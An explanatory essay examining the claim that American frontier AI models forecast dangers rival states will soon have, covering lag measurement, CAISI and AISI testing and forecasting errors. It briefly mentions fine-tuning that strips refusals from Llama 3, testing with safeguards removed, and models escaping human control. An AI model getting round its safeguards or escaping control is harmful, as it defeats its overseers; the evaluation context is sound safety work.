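# Whether US frontier AI models preview the risks that rival states will soon possess

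## The claim that American models preview rivals' risks

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models write and repair software, answer expert questions in the sciences and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A handful of American companies make the leading models, and their closest competitors are Chinese. Many of the models' abilities can be used for harm as readily as for good. For example, a model that helps an engineer find and fix a flaw in a program can also help an intruder find that flaw.

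The American and British governments test frontier models for abilities that bear on national security. In 2025 the US government gave a further reason for testing, which is that hostile states will probably soon have models that pose the same dangers as current American ones. On this view, testing American models also helps forecast foreign threats, which gives defenders time to prepare. The accuracy of the forecast depends on how closely rivals follow American developers and on what a state needs besides the model to pose the threat.

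### The statement in the Action Plan

*America's AI Action Plan* (White House, July 2025), a set of policy recommendations for federal agencies, gives the official version of the argument. It says that because America is ahead for now, the risks in its frontier models are probably "a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess in the near future". Michael Kratsios (the president's science adviser), David Sacks (the special adviser for AI and crypto) and Marco Rubio (as national security adviser) signed the introduction. Most of the plan is about promoting American AI through lighter regulation, faster construction of data centres and exports to allies. The statement about rivals comes near the end, on page 22, in a section on evaluating national security risks in frontier models.

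The same passage lists the dangers as cyberattacks, the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive (CBRNE) weapons, and "novel security vulnerabilities". The section does not explain the last phrase, which could cover both new flaws that models discover in other software and new weaknesses that the models bring into the systems that use them. The passage says only that the most powerful systems "may" pose such risks and that the preview is "likely". It names no adversary and does not say how many months or years "near future" means, and the section cites no evidence for the American lead or for how quickly others follow. Other parts of the plan are more specific about the rival, with proposals on Chinese models and on Chinese influence in international bodies.

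Much of the resulting work falls to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Department of Commerce. The White House asks CAISI to lead evaluations of frontier systems for national security risks, working with the developers and with agencies that have expertise in weapons and cyber operations. CAISI is also to examine adversaries' AI systems used in the American economy for foreign influence and backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input. This includes comparing the capabilities of American and adversary systems, tracking the adoption of foreign ones and assessing the state of international competition. Together with other agencies, CAISI is to recruit leading researchers and keep the government's tests up to date. In earlier pages, the White House also asks it to evaluate Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking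 points, and to help the intelligence agencies collect and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier projects.

Of these tasks, comparing American and foreign systems bears most directly on the preview claim. Testing an American model can reveal a danger, but estimating how far a rival is from having it requires a comparison. Intelligence on foreign projects also matters, since a rival's best model may be unreleased. The plan distinguishes having a model from using it, and calls for the Defense Department and the Director of National Intelligence to regularly compare how far American and adversary security establishments have adopted AI tools.

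### An earlier and broader version

Seven months before the plan, *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) made a related case. Philip Zelikow, a historian and former diplomat, wrote it for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Jason Matheny, who runs the RAND Corporation and earlier worked on technology policy at the National Security Council.

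Zelikow and colleagues complained that "AI safety" had come to mean checking the products of private firms. They wanted governments to prepare as well for what "the worst people in the world" might do with the most advanced models. Government evaluators would take the best models that America had or that others could make, and push them to do whatever an enemy might train or manipulate them to do. Specialists call this capability elicitation. The essay compares it to vaccine research, in which scientists handle, and sometimes create, the pathogen that the vaccine must counter. Zelikow and colleagues expected the work to go as far as building models specifically for their capacity to do harm, which they found morally troubling but thought necessary. The work would help evaluators develop countermeasures and learn the signs that another state was doing the same, which could then guide intelligence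 collection. They thought companies would not do this unprompted, because it promises no profit and because companies lack the classified information about threats.

Both the essay and the plan treat the best available models as a guide to what an enemy will have. The plan assumes an American lead, but Zelikow and colleagues thought it too complacent to believe that the United States was far ahead. They pointed to Hunyuan-Large, a model from the Chinese company Tencent that outperformed the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on a broad range of tests. They also expected some threats that American commercial models would give little warning of. A hostile state might develop models by methods quite unlike those of private companies, or train them on military, police or sensor data that no company holds. They therefore wanted governments to go beyond testing company products. Even if the preview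 claim is correct, it covers only part of the threat they described.

### Weights and safeguards

How a rival can come to possess an American model's capabilities depends on how the developer releases the model. A model consists largely of its parameters, or weights, a very large set of numbers fixed during training that determine how it responds to any input. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, and customers send requests over the internet. The developer of an open-weight model publishes them, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. The White House favours American open-weight models, arguing that start-ups can build on them without depending on a vendor, organisations with sensitive data can run them in-house, and researchers need access to the weights. But a foreign government can also download an open-weight model on the day of its release,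 so the model is hardly a preview of what that government will possess later. The forecast is therefore informative mainly about closed models, whose abilities a rival must reproduce, steal or access through someone else's service.

Safeguards stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. Some are part of the model, such as trained refusals of certain requests. Others surround it, such as filters on inputs and outputs and bans on abusive users. These filters and bans work only while the developer controls access, so they don't apply once someone runs a downloaded copy. Further training can remove the refusals too. Zelikow and colleagues cite a 2024 demonstration by Dmitrii Volkov of how to strip them from Meta's Llama 3 in minutes. They add that a developer cannot recall an open model if a danger is discovered later, and that users may improve the model well beyond what tests showed at its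 release.

Safeguards make it harder to predict from an American model what a rival will be able to do. A hostile state that builds its own version need not install them, so testing an American model with its safeguards on would understate what that state could do. CAISI's May 2026 testing agreements with three developers reflect this problem. The developers may hand over models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*.

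The lag is the time between a leading developer reaching a capability and a following developer reaching it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by about four months on average since January 2026. Warning time is the period between defenders learning of a capability and a rival being able to use it. It can be shorter than the lag if a company keeps a discovery to itself for a while, or longer if a state needs months to turn a model into a working operation.

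### The government institutes

CAISI began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute and belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in 2025, and in the autumn of 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. According to Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, the change followed the federal government's switch from the term "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence", which some experts consider more aspirational than accurate. The Action Plan and the centre's assessments up to mid-2026 use the abbreviation CAISI.

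The centre's mandate, set out on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, follows the plan closely. CAISI makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security, and assesses both American and adversary systems. Its assessments of adversary systems include a report on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026.

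The office is small for the job. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report on the ABC News site, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. By November 2026 the office had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the AP that the White House had recently begun informally supervising the office's leadership. The halt in publication matters because outsiders can check the preview claim only against published comparisons of American and foreign models.

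That British counterpart is the AI Security Institute, which the UK government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The institute says it has £66 million a year, more than a hundred technical staff and access to leading models before their release. Its researchers study how far models can assist cyberattacks, how well safeguards hold, whether models behave as their makers intend, and how people might keep control of models that do not. MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026) reports that the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, after the government abolished its science and technology ministry in July 2026.

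### The developers

As of December 2026, three American companies lead AI development: Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes the GPT series; and Google, whose DeepMind division makes Gemini. According to MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology, all three have testing agreements with CAISI, as do Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI, which makes Grok. The three leaders' strongest models are closed.

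*How far behind is open-source AI?*, a chart of how long open-weight models take to match closed ones, credits the narrowing of the gap since late 2024 to four Chinese developers: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models), Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI, which makes the GLM models) and MiniMax. Two much larger Chinese technology companies also build general-purpose models: Alibaba, with its Qwen series, and Tencent. Because the close followers are Chinese, most of the evidence on the preview claim is about China. "Foreign adversaries" is a wider category. A government with no strong developer of its own may still acquire an advanced capability by downloading a Chinese or American open-weight model, but when it can do so depends on other countries' release decisions.

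### Two readings of "risks"

Strictly speaking, a state possesses a model rather than a risk, and the model creates risks for someone. The plan's wording leaves unclear who faces those risks, so the sentence has two possible meanings.

The claim may refer to dangers that a rival could inflict on others. An intelligence service might use its country's best model to break into American power companies, or a weapons programme might use one to solve a chemistry problem. The claim may also refer to dangers that a rival's own models would pose to the rival itself. A Chinese company might lose control of the AI agents it runs, or a criminal in China might use a Chinese model to make a pathogen.

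Zelikow and colleagues make a similar distinction between threats from hostile people and governments who use advanced models and threats from a highly capable model that escapes human control. Their distinction is based on the cause of the harm, whereas the two readings differ in who is harmed, and the categories overlap. Misuse can harm the country that made the model, and a model that escapes control in one country can do damage in others.

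Most officials mean dangers that a rival could inflict. The White House lists attacks and weapons, refers to adversaries, and justifies the work by its value for national defence and homeland security. The plan also discusses the unpredictability of AI models in a separate section on research, but as a problem that makes them hard for America's own military to use. The mandate on the NIST page likewise directs the centre towards "demonstrable risks" and gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples.

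The choice of reading affects both what a forecaster has to show and who should receive the warning. To threaten others, a rival must want to use the capability and have the people and organisation to do so, whereas it can endanger itself just by building the model and running it without adequate control. If the danger is an attack, American officials have good reason to keep the details of their tests from Beijing. But Chinese engineers are best placed to prevent an accident in a Chinese data centre, and secrecy would leave them less prepared. Zelikow and colleagues addressed both concerns by proposing a small circle of allies for the sensitive defence work, which excluded China, and a wider group on AI safety problems of common concern, which China would be welcome to join if it set up its own safety institute.

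## The inference step by step and what it assumes

The White House moves in a single sentence from America's lead in AI to what its adversaries "will possess". The lead alone doesn't get the argument that far. Other assumptions have to hold as well, and two more are needed before possession becomes a danger that defenders should prepare for. Written out, the argument has six premises:

1. The United States leads in the capability that matters.
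2. Testing American models reveals that capability.
3. Following developers move along the same path.
4. They arrive after a short and fairly stable lag.
5. The rival state can obtain and use what its developers build.
6. Nobody removes the danger in the meantime.

### How each premise could hold or fail

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score of general ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and every model at the top of it since 2023 has been American. But a country can lead overall and still trail in a particular skill. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, announced on 16 July 2026, beat every American model in a contest at building attractive web pages. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, an analysis by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), reports that it also matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently. Neither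 skill is a weapon, but if a rival took a similar lead in a dangerous skill, American models would not preview it.

Testing has revealed a new danger at least once. In April 2026 the British AI Security Institute (AISI) found that two closed American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had recorded. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) recounts the international warnings that followed. But evaluators can also overlook an ability. scaling01 points out that most benchmarks don't try to draw out a model's best performance, because that takes time and money. Evaluators may also never see a model that a company uses only internally. Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, criticised the Action Plan for asking for little transparency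 from American developers, whose internal models may be ahead of anything an adversary has.

Followers move along the same path if they acquire roughly the same mix of abilities in roughly the same order. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 fits this description well. In AISI's tests of particular hacking skills, it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, at all four levels of difficulty, from tasks for technically minded novices to tasks for experts with ten years' experience. Kimi K3, released a month after GLM-5.2, does not fit. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it was well behind the newest American models at hacking, despite its strength in coding. It scored 32.2 per cent, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study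 shows*). GLM-5.2, by contrast, was slightly further ahead in hacking than it was overall. CAISI (2026) judged it similar overall to an American model from December 2025, but similar in hacking to one from February 2026. A Chinese model's general standing is therefore an unreliable guide to how dangerous it is in one field.

The lag has been short, but it has varied more than "fairly stable" suggests. Epoch AI puts the average Chinese lag since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to 14, so a defender who planned on the average could have had three months less than expected or seven more. The lag might also grow. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, so an advance that depends mainly on scale could be hard for such companies to copy.

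The White House wants the lag to grow. The Action Plan proposes tighter controls on exports of advanced chips and the machinery for making them, to stop adversaries "free-riding on our innovation and investment". If those controls worked well enough, the plan's expectation about the "near future" would turn out wrong. Better Chinese chips would shorten the lag. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes Chinese hardware as closing the gap on paper, but says Chinese developers prefer Western chips when they can get them because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented.

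A state can download an open-weight model, but it needs skilled staff and enough chips to use it. In a war, scaling01 argues, the number of copies each side could run and their speed would matter, as well as the model's quality. Test results may also overstate what a model can do. Martin (2026) notes in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that the simulated networks AISI uses have no active human defenders. A model that takes over one of these networks might therefore still fail against a guarded one.

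Defenders can make the last premise false by using an American model to find and repair the flaws in their software. A rival's model that finds the same flaws a few months later is then of little use against them. The premise holds where repairs are slow, for example in industrial equipment that its owners can rarely switch off. It also holds where the danger lies in a general skill, because repairing one flaw does not stop a model from finding the next.

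The previewed danger arrives only if all six premises hold, so modest doubts about each one add up. If, for illustration, each premise has a 90 per cent chance of holding given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all six hold is 0.9 to the sixth power, or about 53 per cent. At 95 per cent each, it is about 74 per cent. These figures cover only the previewed danger, and a rival might still become dangerous in a way that American models did not preview.

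### Leading indicators and forecasts

A leading indicator is something observed now that tends to precede something else, and so helps to predict it. When cities grant more building permits, for example, construction usually picks up some months later, although permit holders don't have to build. A forecaster goes further and commits to an event, a date and preferably a probability, so that others can check the result.

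The Action Plan treats American models as a leading indicator but sets no date by which the claim could be proved wrong. The blogger scaling01 did make a dated forecast, by fitting a line to the scores of the best Chinese models on Epoch AI's index and extending it to the estimated score of Claude Mythos Preview. The line reaches that score on 7 March 2027, with a 90 per cent band from 28 December 2026 to 18 June 2027. Martin quotes a looser forecast from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that what the best closed models can do in December 2026 will probably be available in open-weight models in 2027.

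Using the indicator as a forecast requires assuming that the past relation between leaders and followers will continue. In July 2026, AISI declined to assume this. Its researchers had found that the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in hacking, but the open-weight models had only reached the level of closed models released up to February. They cautioned that the result was not a prediction of whether open-weight models would reproduce the larger jumps of April.

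A long run of successful catch-ups does not prove the rule that rivals catch up. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999), a book based on articles written for CIA analysts between 1978 and 1986, describes an experiment by the psychologist P. C. Wason. Wason gave people the sequence 2, 4, 6 and asked them to discover the rule behind it by proposing sequences of their own. Most tried sequences that fitted their first guess, such as 8, 10, 14 for "ascending even numbers". The actual rule was any three ascending numbers, and only six of 29 people were right the first time they thought they had the answer.

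Observers of Chinese AI can make the same mistake. Each new Chinese model that matches an older American one fits the preview claim, but it fits equally well with the idea, which scaling01 also raises, that Chinese developers train for the benchmarks everybody watches. In that case, dangerous capabilities that those benchmarks don't measure might not follow on the same schedule. Heuer advised looking for evidence that could prove a belief wrong. Here that would be a dangerous capability in an American model that no follower reproduced for several years, or one that appeared in a Chinese model first.

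### False alarms and misses

Anyone who relies on the indicator can make two kinds of error. The first is a false alarm, in which an American model displays a dangerous capability but the rival never acquires it, or acquires it and never uses it. Defenders then spend money and attention on a threat that does not come, and may be slower to respond to the next warning. False alarms are hard to count because, when defenders repair their systems and no attack follows, an observer can't easily tell whether the warning was mistaken or the repairs deterred the attacker.

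US models fail to preview a risk when a rival develops the capability first or reaches it by another route, such as the specialised military training that Zelikow and colleagues feared. A rival could also steal an American model. Christopher Covino of IAPS warned that foreign adversaries could benefit from unreleased American models if they broke in. A state that stole such a model might have the capability before defenders had heard of it.

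Defenders who are not watching rival developers can also be surprised by a capability that American models did preview. According to Oliver Guest of IAPS, many American policymakers seemed to be caught off guard by the Chinese company DeepSeek, although some public sources had pointed to its importance months earlier. DeepSeek was following American developers at the time, but policymakers had misjudged how closely, and more tests of American models would not have corrected that.

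Someone who acts on weaker evidence will have fewer misses and more false alarms. How far to go depends on what each error costs. Preparation is worthwhile when

p × L > C

where p is the probability of the attack, L the loss that preparation would prevent and C the cost of preparing. If repairs cost $1 million and would prevent a loss of $10 million, they pay for themselves at any probability above 10 per cent. Repairing software passes this test easily, because it also protects against criminals and other states. A measure aimed at a single rival, such as an export ban, has fewer side benefits and needs a more reliable forecast to justify it.

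### Mirror-imaging

Heuer warned analysts against mirror-imaging, or filling gaps in their knowledge of an opponent by assuming it will act as their own side would. In 1977 American intelligence had evidence of what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa. Many officials, particularly those who knew least about the country, dismissed it because they thought South Africa had no enemy against whom a nuclear weapon would be useful. South Africa later built such weapons. Before India's nuclear tests in 1998, American analysts assumed that fear of economic sanctions would deter the new Indian government. Admiral David Jeremiah, who reviewed the failure to predict the tests, called the underlying error the "everybody-thinks-like-us mind-set".

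Heuer conceded that an analyst with no insight into the other side may have no other basis for judgment, but advised against putting much confidence in the result.

The preview claim uses American models to predict Chinese ones, but this is mostly not mirror-imaging where the models' abilities are concerned. Heuer's examples of mirror-imaging concern motives and decisions, which analysts had to guess. Chinese and American developers train similar kinds of model on similar data, much of it public text and code, which is a physical reason to expect similar abilities. Evaluators can also check that expectation by giving both models the same test, as AISI did with GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6. No one in 1977 could test the South African government's intentions this way.

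Developers' priorities are less certain. scaling01 found that none of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published for Kimi K3 covered hacking, biology or chemistry. The company may have had little interest in those abilities, which would fit the model's weak hacking results, or it may have preferred not to advertise them. An American analyst who assumed that Moonshot shared Anthropic's priorities would have expected Kimi K3 to be better at hacking than it was.

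Release decisions give a clearer example. Anthropic restricts access to its Mythos models. An analyst who expected a Chinese company to restrict a comparable model as tightly would have thought mainly about what the Chinese state might do with it. But in November 2026, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3. The analyst would have overlooked the other governments and criminal groups that could now run it.

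Analysts are most at risk of mirror-imaging when they ask what a state will do with a model. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, who heads China's Ministry of State Security, published a list of six major AI risks in the journal of the country's internet regulator. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen began with the threat to China's "political security, institutional security, and ideological security" from people who use AI to spread rumours and discontent. Chen also named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking.

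Chinese and American security officials therefore worry about the same models when it comes to hacking, although the Americans see them as a preview of what rivals will have and the Chinese see them as a foreign threat that already exists. Their priorities otherwise differ. If the ministry first uses its best models to find and silence critics, American officials will learn little about that use from tests for hacking and weapons skills. A published article is weak evidence of what an intelligence service intends, but it is better evidence than an American official's idea of what a sensible rival would do.

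### The margin for defenders

A correct warning helps only if defenders can act on it before the rival arrives. The time they have to spare is

margin = forward-looking lag − delay before defenders learn of the capability − time needed to fix the weaknesses

The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. The margin is that lag, plus any months the state spends preparing an operation, minus the time defenders need to finish their work. Defenders finish first if the margin is positive, and if it is negative they are exposed for that length of time.

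Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking ability prompted the warnings of spring 2026, is an example. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026. If the lag runs from that date and defenders learned of the capability the same day, the delay is zero. If repairs then take six months, they end in early October.

Published estimates suggest three values for the lag. The lower end of AISI's range for hacking is four months. CAISI (2026) judged the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro to be eight months behind the frontier in April 2026. The trend line from scaling01 reaches Mythos Preview's score in March 2027, eleven months after the announcement. The table gives the margin for each lag and the results for faster and slower repairs.

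| Assumed lag | Rival's arrival | Margin if repairs take 3 months | Margin if repairs take 6 months | Margin if repairs take 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | August 2026 | +1 month | −2 months | −8 months |
| 8 months | December 2026 | +5 months | +2 months | −4 months |
| 11 months | March 2027 | +8 months | +5 months | −1 month |

These figures are illustrative, because the repair times are assumptions and the lags were measured in different ways. AISI and CAISI measured how long ago the leaders were at the followers' current level, which will understate the lag if the leaders have since sped up. The 11-month figure is a forward-looking estimate, but it covers general ability rather than hacking. It also depends on the blogger's own conversion of Anthropic's figures, because Epoch AI had not scored Mythos Preview. When scaling01 fitted separate lines to Moonshot and Z.ai,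 the two fastest-improving Chinese companies, the lag was a little under nine months for each. With six-month repairs, that would cut the margin from five months to less than three.

The delay may not have been zero either. Anthropic's documentation shows that employees had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the announcement, though scaling01 cautions that this may have been an earlier version. If the lags were counted from February, the rival would catch up six weeks sooner but defenders would still start in April, so each margin in the table would shrink by six weeks. If repairs took six months, the eight-month lag would then leave defenders about two weeks to spare. Chinese companies can also use a model internally before they release it, and their government may get access at that stage, so a lag measured between public releases can overstate the time available.

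Defenders have different margins. A large software company that hears of a flaw at once and can update its product in weeks may be safe even with the four-month lag, while a hospital that hears later and has to wait for a supplier may be exposed with all three lags.

Later test results give a rough check on the assumed lags. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares an Anthropic model from June with a Moonshot model released in October, whose weights followed in November. If Mythos 5 is at least as good at hacking as Mythos Preview was, the lag from Mythos Preview in April was about six months to the Moonshot model's release and seven to its open weights. If repairs take six months, the margin is between zero and one month.

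## How the lag between countries is measured

The lags of four, eight and eleven months assumed above come from researchers who used different tests and asked somewhat different questions. But they all placed American and Chinese models on one scale of ability, then counted the months between the release of an American model and the release of the Chinese model that matched it.

No single benchmark can be used to compare models for long. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older and much easier test, so their scores would not show which model was better. A test that is far too hard is no more useful, because every model scores zero. Researchers therefore have to combine many tests of different difficulty, although few models have been tested on all of them.

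### Item response theory

Item response theory comes from educational testing, where examiners wanted to compare students who had sat different papers. CAISI treats each AI model as a student and each task as an exam question. A model has an ability θ and a task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model completes the task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. A model succeeds half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty, 73 per cent of the time when its ability is one unit higher, and 27 per cent of the time when it is one unit lower.

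Model ability and task difficulty can't be observed directly, so CAISI estimates them from a table of which models completed which tasks. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce the table. It has to estimate both together, since a task counts as hard if strong models fail it, and a model counts as strong if it completes hard tasks. Missing results have little effect on the estimates as long as enough models have taken overlapping tests, but an estimate based on few results is less certain. UK AISI and CAISI scored Kimi K3's hacking ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, and the margin of error was wider than for other models.

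The formula also gives a simple way to compare two models. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, which here equals e^(θ − δ). If models A and B attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out:

odds for A / odds for B = e^(θA − θB)

A given difference in ability therefore multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task, easy or hard. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which describes the method more fully, uses a scale on which a difference of 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, as in chess ratings. Only differences between scores are meaningful, because adding 100 points to every ability and every difficulty would not change any prediction.

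### The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. In the results, published on 1 May, it scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, each with a margin of error of 28 points. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times as high. CAISI's rougher rule, that the odds triple with every 200 points, gives a factor between 12 and 13.

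A model with 14 times the odds of completing a task will complete fewer than 14 times as many tasks. If V4 Pro completes a task 10 per cent of the time, the formula predicts that GPT-5.5 will complete it 61 per cent of the time. If V4 Pro completes it half the time, the prediction for GPT-5.5 is 93 per cent. The difference almost disappears on tasks that V4 Pro nearly always completes.

The results on individual benchmarks differ by less than this. GPT-5.5 solved 71 per cent of a set of difficult hacking challenges, while V4 Pro solved 32 per cent, a figure that CAISI estimated from part of the set. GPT-5.5's odds of success were therefore about five times as high. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of repairing real software, the models scored 81 and 74 per cent, an odds ratio of only 1.5. Benchmark averages should narrow the gap somewhat, because they include tasks that both models find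 easy and tasks that neither can do. But the difference between the two ratios also suggests that a single ability score describes V4 Pro only roughly, since it was far behind at some kinds of work and close behind at others.

To convert score differences into months, CAISI plots scores against release dates and fits a straight line to each country's frontier models, defined as those that outscored every earlier model from that country. The Chinese line runs roughly eight months behind the American one. Comparing V4 Pro with individual American models gives the same lag, since its closest match, GPT-5, was about eight months old.

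The margin of error in the scores has little effect on the estimated lag. If V4 Pro equalled GPT-5, the American frontier had climbed about 460 points in eight months, or nearly 60 a month. An error of 28 points in V4 Pro's score would therefore shift the lag by about half a month, whereas the choice of benchmarks shifted it by six months.

### Which benchmarks to use

DeepSeek's technical report said that V4 Pro performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. That implies a lag of about two months on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, compared with eight months on CAISI's.

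CAISI's suite included two held-out benchmarks, which testers keep from the public so that models cannot have trained on them. In PortBench, a model rewrites a program in another programming language. The other, ARC-AGI-2, is a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, and CAISI used a version that only a few outside parties may have seen. V4 Pro scored much lower than Opus 4.6 on both, with 44 per cent against 60 on PortBench and 46 against 63 on ARC-AGI-2. It kept up or came close on all but one of the public tests. It scored 90 per cent to Opus 4.6's 91 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 97 to 92 on a set of competition mathematics problems. But on the hacking challenges, which DeepSeek's own report had not included, V4 Pro scored 32 per cent to Opus 4.6's 46.

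V4 Pro may have done better on most public tests because its training data included their questions. DeepSeek may also have trained the model heavily on tasks like those in well-known benchmarks, which would raise its scores even if no questions leaked. Or the held-out tests may require skills that V4 Pro lacks. This third explanation is unlikely to be sufficient, since the pattern also appears within software engineering, where V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by five percentage points on the public SWE-Bench Verified and by 16 on PortBench. However, these two benchmarks test different kinds of programming, so the comparison is not conclusive.

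Developers who use public benchmarks to measure the lag probably underestimate it. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open-weight models were eight to ten months behind closed ones on private tests but only four to six months behind on public ones. Z.ai placed its GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found the model significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

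CAISI's choice of tests is also open to criticism. CAISI, an American agency, found the Chinese model V4 Pro further behind than its developer had, using tests that CAISI selected and, in one case, wrote and kept secret. CAISI says it committed to its overall suite in advance and did not choose benchmarks by their results. This rules out picking tests because V4 Pro did badly on them, but the suite could still be unrepresentative. CAISI gave five fields equal weight, and the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles were the only abstract reasoning test among the nine V4 Pro took, so they carried a fifth of the weight. When CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 two months later, it used four fields and left out abstract reasoning.

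Test conditions also affect the measured lag. CAISI found that mathematics scores fell by 5 to 10 per cent without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. It disabled the outer safeguards on the leading American models because refusals would have lowered their scores, particularly in hacking, and made the lag look shorter. All the models kept the refusals they had learned in training, so their scores may understate what they can do.

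### Looking back and looking ahead

The distance between two trend lines can be read in two ways. Suppose that the leader is now G points ahead, that its scores rise by b points a month and that the follower's rise by c points a month. The leader gained its last G points in G/b months, so that is how long ago it stood where the follower is today. The follower still has G points to gain and will need G/c months. Therefore

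backward-looking lag = G / b

forward-looking lag = G / c

The forward-looking and backward-looking lags are equal only if both sides improve at the same rate. If the leader improves twice as fast, the forward-looking lag is twice the backward-looking one. If the follower improves faster, the forward-looking lag is shorter, and the follower catches up after G/(c − b) months, where G is the current capability gap and c and b are the monthly rates of improvement of the follower and the leader.

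Whether US models preview rivals' risks depends on the forward-looking lag, which is how long rivals will take to match what American models can do now. Most published figures instead give the backward-looking lag, which is how long ago American models could do what rival models do now, because measuring it requires no forecast. These figures do show what past forecasts should have been. If a Chinese model matches an American one from eight months ago, the correct forecast at that time was eight months. But they cover only capabilities that rivals have already matched, and the latest American advances may take longer to match.

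The two lags can differ by months, as they did when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, scaling01 found Anthropic's scores rising by 25 points a year and Moonshot's by 13.8. Moonshot's trend line was about ten points below Mythos Preview at the announcement. That gap equals a little under five months of progress at Anthropic's rate and between eight and nine months at Moonshot's. Anthropic's rate falls to 18.1 points a year without Mythos Preview, so much of the difference depends on one model.

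In Epoch AI's comparison of open-weight and closed models in 2026, open-weight models trailed by an average of four months and eight points. Those figures imply that closed models gained about two points a month over that period, or 24 a year, but Epoch AI measures a rise of 14 points a year at the frontier since September 2024. At the slower rate, an open-weight developer would need nearly seven months to gain eight points.

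Scores rise in steps, because developers release models only every few weeks or months. An analyst can match a Chinese model to the American model scoring just above it, which gives a shorter lag, or just below it, which gives a longer one. Another option is to compare lines fitted to the scores. Epoch AI calculates the lag for every day. It takes the best Chinese model available and counts back to the last date when the best American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. This lag grows by one day every day between Chinese releases, so measuring it on the day of a release gives the shortest figure.

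Extending a backward-looking lag into the future is risky. Jamie Dborin, the founder of the company Doubleword, did so for open-weight models, and the title of his post gives the forecast: *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*. On that day, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed models.

Forecasts also depend on the units of the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares Epoch AI's index to IQ, where the modelling assumptions determine the size of each step. Five points at one end of the scale need not be the same gain in ability as five at the other. Matching a Chinese model to an older American one avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the scores, which stretching part of the scale would not change. The problem does affect straight-line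 forecasts, since a line that is straight on one scale can curve on another. Ho and colleagues partly answer this objection by showing that frontier scores rose in roughly a straight line even though their statistical model had no information about dates.

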